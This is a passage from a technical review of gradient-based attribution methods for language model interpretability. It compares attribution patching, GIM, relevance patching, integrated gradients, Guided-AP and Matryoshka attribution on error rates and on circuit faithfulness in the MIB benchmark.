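| Units before GELU, Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 67% |
| Units before GELU, Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 56% |
| Units after GELU, Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% | 7% |
| Units after GELU, Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% | 2% |

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of attribution patching's error comes from the response of later layers and that the curvature of the patched component itself doesn't predict it, but their own results for MLP units suggest otherwise. Setting a unit's pre-activation to its value on the contrasting prompt also sets its activation to its value there, so patching either one has the same true effect, and the signal passes through the same later layers. The only difference is that the gradient estimate for the pre-activation also has to pass through GELU. If the samples are comparable, GELU accounts for most of the 35 per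 cent error, and the rest of the network for about 4 to 6 per cent.

Their evidence against local curvature has a gap. The second derivative of the outcome L with respect to a unit's pre-activation p has two parts:

d²L/dp² = GELU″(p) × ∂L/∂a + GELU′(p)² × ∂²L/∂a²

Here a is the unit's activation. The first part is the unit's own curvature, scaled by how strongly the outcome depends on the unit. The second part comes from later layers. But Zhang and Wang give the local correction as ½ GELU″(p) δ², where δ is the change in p. This omits the factor ∂L/∂a, so it gives a change in activation instead of the required change in log probability.

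Suppose a unit's pre-activation rises from 0 to 0.5, which raises its activation by 0.346, and each unit of activation adds 0.05 to the log probability. The true effect is 0.05 × 0.346 = 0.0173. The gradient estimate is 0.0125, which is 28 per cent too low. Adding the local correction with the missing factor gives 0.0175, which is almost exact, but omitting the factor gives 0.112, more than six times the true effect.

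If the experiment used the formula as printed, errors above 750 per cent are to be expected. The finding that local and network curvature are almost uncorrelated has the same problem, because it compares GELU″(p) with the full second derivative without the scaling. The claim is sounder for attention heads, because a head's output passes through no activation function of its own, so all the error in its score must come from later layers.

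For a head and a unit on a direct path, this source of error is easy to avoid. The edge score multiplies the change in the unit's pre-activation by GELU's slope and then by ∂L/∂a. One can replace the first two factors with the actual change in activation:

edge score = [GELU(p) − GELU(p′)] × ∂L/∂a

where p′ is the pre-activation after replacing the head's signal. This needs no extra runs, although Zhang and Wang didn't test it. The benefit would usually be smaller than the table suggests, because a single head tends to change a unit's input less than a change of prompt does.

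Two methods designed mainly to correct gradients through attention only slightly reduced the error for MLP units. In a test on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the error from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent for heads, but only from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent for units before GELU. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, reduced these errors to 2.6 and 31.4 per cent. The AtP* result may not be a fair test of the original method, because Zhang and Wang reimplemented it and describe its GradDrop step differently. In their description, GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues block the gradient at one layer at a time.

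### Correcting errors with a few exact measurements

The errors of attribution patching follow patterns, so measuring a few of them can improve the other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* tested this with a method called Guided-AP, using activation patching as the reference and the difference between two answers' logits as the metric. The tasks were naming the right person, completing facts and making a verb agree with its subject.

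On a single prompt, the errors in many components' estimates have the same sign. Guided-AP measures a small sample of components exactly, including some with large estimates and some with small ones, and adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. If the typical estimate in the sample is 0.02 too low, all the unmeasured estimates go up by 0.02. The method uses the rest of its budget to measure the components with the largest estimates.

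With 256 exact measurements per layer, this method had a 17 to 26 per cent lower average error for MLP units in Gemma 2 9B than a comparison method that used the same computing time but measured only the effects with the largest estimates. The reductions were 11 to 24 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B. In Gemma, the remaining errors added up to about 1 per cent of the total size of the effects.

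The correction needs a representative sample. Using the median error of the *largest* estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on the Gemma name task. With a good sample, the correction mostly improves estimates of the many smaller effects. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important units in Gemma, so the correction would add little for someone who only wants to know which units matter most.

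The errors in gradient scores also recur across prompts. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Guided-AP measured some effects on a set of calibration prompts, averaged each head's error, and used that average to correct the head's average score on new prompts. On the fact task, this reduced the error of the average scores by 75 to 79 per cent without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the average measured effects from the calibration prompts as the estimates instead gave 6 to 15 times as much error as correcting the gradient scores. A head's effect varies between prompts, and the gradient captures much of that variation.

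The correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52 per cent on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. This is probably because the calibration measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were large, and their errors on those prompts weren't typical. The correction had no clear benefit on verb agreement.

### Relevance patching in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues compared relevance patching with integrated gradients on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked components by their scores, kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. They then measured the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. They did not check individual scores against individual interventions.

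A circuit's **faithfulness** is the share of this difference that survives, where 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component replaced. They also measured **completeness** by replacing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. The ideal result is 0, because then the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit. They found the circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs.

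With relevance patching, about 200 MLP units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more units for the same result, and took ten backward passes compared with one for relevance patching. Relevance patching also did better than integrated gradients when there were no contrasting prompts and both methods used a baseline of zero.

Arora and colleagues also tested the two methods on connections between pairs of units. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked units, they scored up to 500,000 connections per example by the effect of one unit on the activation of another. They then kept the highest-scoring connections and ran the circuit. Relevance patching with the gradient blocked at the MLP layers between the two units reached more than 80 per cent faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. It did better than integrated gradients and relevance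 patching with the gradient unblocked.

Of these tests, this one is the closest to testing what activates a unit, because the scores estimate changes in a unit's activation. But the sources were MLP units instead of heads, and the scores were still evaluated by the model's output. A connection with a badly wrong score could remain in the circuit as long as it ranked high enough.

### Faithful circuits from inaccurate scores

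The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) also scores methods by the circuits they find. It covers twelve model-task combinations across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include naming the right person, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, or of the connections between them.

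For each method, the benchmark keeps between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the components, sets the others to their values on a contrasting prompt, and measures faithfulness by a difference in logits. The main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that work against the right answer can raise the logit difference above that of the whole model. A random ranking scores about 0.25. The axis for circuit size is linear, so half of it covers circuits that keep at least half of the components, and very small circuits have little effect on the score.

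Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, ran many methods on this benchmark, including exact patching of each component on its own. These are average scores for heads and MLP layers on the validation data:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Exact patching, restoring one component in the contrasting run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 |
| Relevance patching | 0.72 |
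| Exact patching, replacing one component in the original run | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

Exact patching measures the true effect of each single intervention, but it produced less faithful circuits than integrated gradients or GIM. It also needed 63,000 to 144,000 forward runs per task, compared with at most 10,000 backward passes for integrated gradients.

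#### Why exact effects can give worse circuits

A circuit test replaces many components at once, while single-component patching replaces one. The difference matters when components can substitute for each other or only work together. Suppose two heads each write 1, and a later component responds to their sum. If its output is the sum capped at 1, either head is enough. If its output is the sum minus 1, with a minimum of 0, it needs both heads. With both heads present, the output is 1 in either case.

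| Later component | Remove one head | Restore one head | Integrated gradients, both heads together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both heads are needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each kind of exact patching gives both heads a score of zero in one of the cases. A circuit that left out both heads would then fail. Integrated gradients give each head a score of 0.5 in both cases. This score isn't the effect of any single intervention, but it keeps either head from ranking last.

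*Matryoshka Attribution* ranked head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small highly, while exact patching and integrated gradients placed it among the lowest components. This head belongs to the published circuit for naming the right person. Other heads can take over its function, so removing it alone may have little effect, which may explain the low rankings. If so, integrated gradients don't always solve this problem either.

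A circuit also depends only on the order of the scores, mainly near the cut-off. If a method halved every effect, each estimate would be 50 per cent too low, but the circuits would be the same. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Spectral Circuit Analysis, which ranks heads and MLP weight matrices by patterns that gradients share across paraphrases of a prompt, without estimating the effects of interventions. In GPT-2 Small, the heads in its top-ten slices all belonged to the known circuit for naming the right person.

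#### GIM

GIM scored almost three times as high as attribution patching on the circuit quality benchmark, but it was significantly less accurate on 12 of 13 tasks in Zhang and Wang's test on the five most important heads. On the GPT-2 name task, GIM's error was 54.71 per cent, compared with 18.07 per cent for attribution patching.

One possible reason is that GIM divides the attention scores by 2 before taking the softmax in the backward pass, which makes the softmax less flat where attention is saturated. In the earlier example of saturated attention, the weight on a token drops by 0.878. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of only 0.020, while GIM predicts 0.181, which is still too small but much easier to notice.

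However, when a head splits its attention between two tokens with equal scores, the true slope of the attention weight is 0.25, and GIM uses only 0.125. GIM can therefore detect a component that the ordinary gradient misses but halve a correct estimate for another. *Matryoshka Attribution* describes GIM as also halving the gradient where attention weights multiply the copied content. A head whose signal passes through the values of two later heads would then keep only a quarter of its gradient along that route.

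#### Learning the ranking

*Matryoshka Attribution* learns a ranking by training on the circuit test itself. At each step, it picks a random number of components to keep and gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 based on its current score. It then uses these weights to mix each component's output with its output on the contrasting prompt. If keeping more of a component helps the model prefer the right answer, its score rises. The version that ranks connections leads the official MIB leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

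These scores don't estimate the effects of interventions. The method uses them only to compare components, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. The method's lead on the benchmark is good evidence that it finds components that work well together, which is what it was trained to do.

A separate test checked whether the rankings find units that earlier work had identified through interventions. Feucht and colleagues had listed MLP units in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that help compute answers about addition, hours, months and weekdays. With suitable settings, Matryoshka attribution recovered these units at least as well as integrated gradients, but with a very small value for one constant in its optimiser, it did no better than chance. Two older methods that learn which components to keep also did no better than chance, although they had scored 1.35 and 1.48 on the benchmark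 for heads and MLP layers, beating ten-step integrated gradients at 1.30.

The rankings in the main benchmark differed most for MLP layers. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked MLP layers very differently. Methods that give similar rankings for heads therefore won't necessarily give similar results for what those heads feed into.

#### Conflicting results for relevance patching

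In their study of Llama units, Arora and colleagues report that relevance patching was the best attribution method on MIB. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, which has the same first author, it scored only 0.72, well below integrated gradients. Freezing the attention weights doesn't explain the low score, because a version that let the gradient through them reached only 0.85. The later study tuned and reran several of the other methods, which may account for part of the difference. Relevance patching may also work better for choosing among individual units than among whole MLP layers, so its success with 200 units and its low score here don't necessarily conflict.

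More accurate estimates can still help to find circuits. Zhang and Wang applied their five-step correction to connections in six of the MIB settings. In five of them, it gave better circuits than both edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures. The exception was the name task in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 and the five-step correction 2.15. Yet when used to score individual heads on that task, the same correction reduced the error of attribution patching from 16.53 to 6.58 per cent.

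### From the model's output to a single unit

Gradient estimates of a head's effect on a unit may have smaller errors than these, because an estimate for the output passes through every layer after the head, while an estimate for a unit passes only through the layers in between. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang measured how quickly the curvature changes as a head's output moves towards its replacement. The median fell from 0.065 for heads in the first layer to 0.0001 for heads in the last, so the estimates should be more reliable when fewer layers follow. Gemma 2 2B showed no such trend, so the advantage may be smaller in other models.

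The unit's own threshold can have the opposite effect. If a head switches the unit on, a gradient taken while the unit is off may miss the head's effect entirely. A change in the output combines the effects of thousands of units, so errors at some can cancel errors at others, but a measurement of a single unit has no such averaging.

Rankings are less likely to carry over than error sizes, because the heads that matter most to the answer may not be the ones that activate a given unit. A method could therefore score perfectly on MIB without showing which heads activate that unit.

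The studies of linear contributions and of links between heads and units leave a similar gap. Three of them measured effects on the model's output: a token's logit (Baroni and colleagues), a token's probability (Neo and colleagues) and the choice of verb (Yao and colleagues). Knittel and Pfister measured the units' own pre-activations, but only with the normaliser and all indirect paths frozen.
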